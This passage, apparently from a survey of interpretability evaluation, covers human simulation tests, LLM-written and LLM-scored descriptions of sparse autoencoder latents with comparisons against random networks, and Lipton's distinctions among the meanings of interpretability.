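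The results depend on who takes the test. Hase and Bansal required participants to have taken a course in computer science or statistics because the explanations used probabilities. Some participants still found it hard to remember what they had learned once the examples were taken away. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect experts to prefer larger and more sophisticated explanations than other people do. In *InterroLang* (2023), four of the six participants in the simulation test had co-written the paper, which makes it hard to generalise the results to ordinary users.

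Simulation accuracy can also be high without any explanation of the model. The RoBERTa classifier with random top layers gave nearly every IMDB review the same label, so anyone could predict its output after seeing a few examples. It would score close to 100 per cent without an explanation, and adding one could barely improve the score. Zafar and colleagues also point out that predicting a nearly perfect classifier's output is almost the same task as labelling the text correctly. A good reader would score highly without knowing anything about the network. Testing on equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions prevents this, but half the score then depends on mistakes that the classifier rarely makes.

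*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports that earlier studies had mixed results on whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Visual attributions didn't help people predict the answers of a model that answers questions about images. In another study, participants saw only the explanations and found those based on erasing words or on attention useful for predicting the output, but the explanations may simply have revealed the answer.

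### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can replace the human participant and predict what happens inside a network. The predictions usually concern a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations (internal values) of one layer from a small number of active units. Researchers hope that each unit, or *latent*, corresponds to a recognisable concept, but an autoencoder often has tens of thousands of latents, too many to describe by hand.

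In 2023, OpenAI introduced the standard procedure for scoring single neurons. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes it, GPT-4 reads five 64-token excerpts on which the neuron was most active and writes a description of the neuron. The activations are shown as whole numbers from 0 to 10. Using only this description, GPT-4 then predicts the neuron's activations on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

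Suppose a neuron's activations on the six words of "The beautiful images and solemn words" are 0, 8, 0, 0, 2 and 0, and its description is "words of praise". Given this description, a language model might predict an activation of 10 for "beautiful" and 0 for every other word. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.97, although the description doesn't cover the neuron's response to "solemn".

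Two scores that take less compute use yes-or-no judgements. In *detection*, a judge decides which excerpts contain tokens that activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports both scores on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score shows that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. Llama-3.1-70B wrote and tested descriptions of 100 latents per autoencoder. For the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped.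 The scores differed more for small models.

The scores did, however, depend on tokens having consistent representations. In a control where Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, fuzzing scores fell almost to chance. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues add that a random network still performs a simple computation, and the descriptions may be true of it. They object to treating a high average score as evidence of learned, abstract features, and recommend comparing it with the score of a random network.

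Two papers from 2026 raise further doubts about the validity of these scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* argues that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in the scores. If so, a difference between two networks means little unless the same pipeline scored both. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examines structural shortcuts, which are clues in the evaluation data that could let a scorer do well without using the description. One of its controls trains the same scoring model with the description left blank, so any success there can't be due to the description.

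*DECODE* (2026) points out that the latents have no known correct descriptions to check against, and that language models both write and grade the descriptions. It uses agreement among independently generated descriptions as a sign of reliability. This can catch a careless description, but language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

Comparing explanations of a model with those written by human experts is only a partial solution. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) made this comparison for an automated system that explains what a model's components do, using six tasks from the literature. The system seemed competitive with the experts, but the experts' explanations could be subjective or incomplete, and the system might have memorized the published findings or guessed them.

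Even a perfectly valid score would rate only one description of one latent. An average over latents depends on the network, the autoencoder and the language model that wrote the descriptions, so a different autoencoder trained on the same network could give a different average. If 99 of 100 latents respond to single words and have excellent descriptions, the average will be high even when a classifier's decision depends on the one latent nobody can describe. Weighting each latent by its effect on the output would help, but latents, like tokens, can be redundant or interact, so their separate effects may not add up to their combined effect.

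### One word for several properties

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" refers to several distinct ideas and has no agreed technical meaning. He separates four of them:

- *Simulatability*, in a stricter sense than Hase and Bansal's, means that a person could carry out every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
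- *Algorithmic transparency* means that people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that it reaches a unique solution.
- *Post-hoc interpretability* means that one can extract useful information from a trained model without necessarily learning how it works. Attributions belong here.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model with thousands of inputs has a well-understood training procedure, but nobody could work through the model by hand. Lipton therefore argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large enough one can be less transparent than a small neural network. A linear model's weights can also be hard to interpret. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features for old age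 or weak immunity.

Shanklin and colleagues later argued similarly that faithfulness is not fully specified until someone says what an explanation claims. If Lipton is right, asking whether RoBERTa is less interpretable than BERT also requires saying which criteria for interpretability are meant.

A measure can still be useful if it is tied to one task. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to match the evaluation to the claim. Suppose moderators need to know which comments a toxicity classifier will flag. Researchers can test how well those moderators predict its output on comments from their own site, with and without explanations. The moderators then learn how well they can predict what the classifier will flag, which gives them a reason to choose one classifier over another, though the test doesn't measure the classifier's interpretability in general. Lipton would probably agree, since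 he asks only that any claim about interpretability use a specific definition and that post-hoc methods have a stated objective and evidence that they achieve it.

The properties that different definitions of interpretability describe may still be related in practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and performance on the task in each cell. One cell might record how well a shallow decision tree helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. If a few underlying factors predicted most of the table, researchers could measure those factors to estimate how well a method would do on a new task. Filling in the table would be expensive because each cell requires an experiment with people doing the real work.
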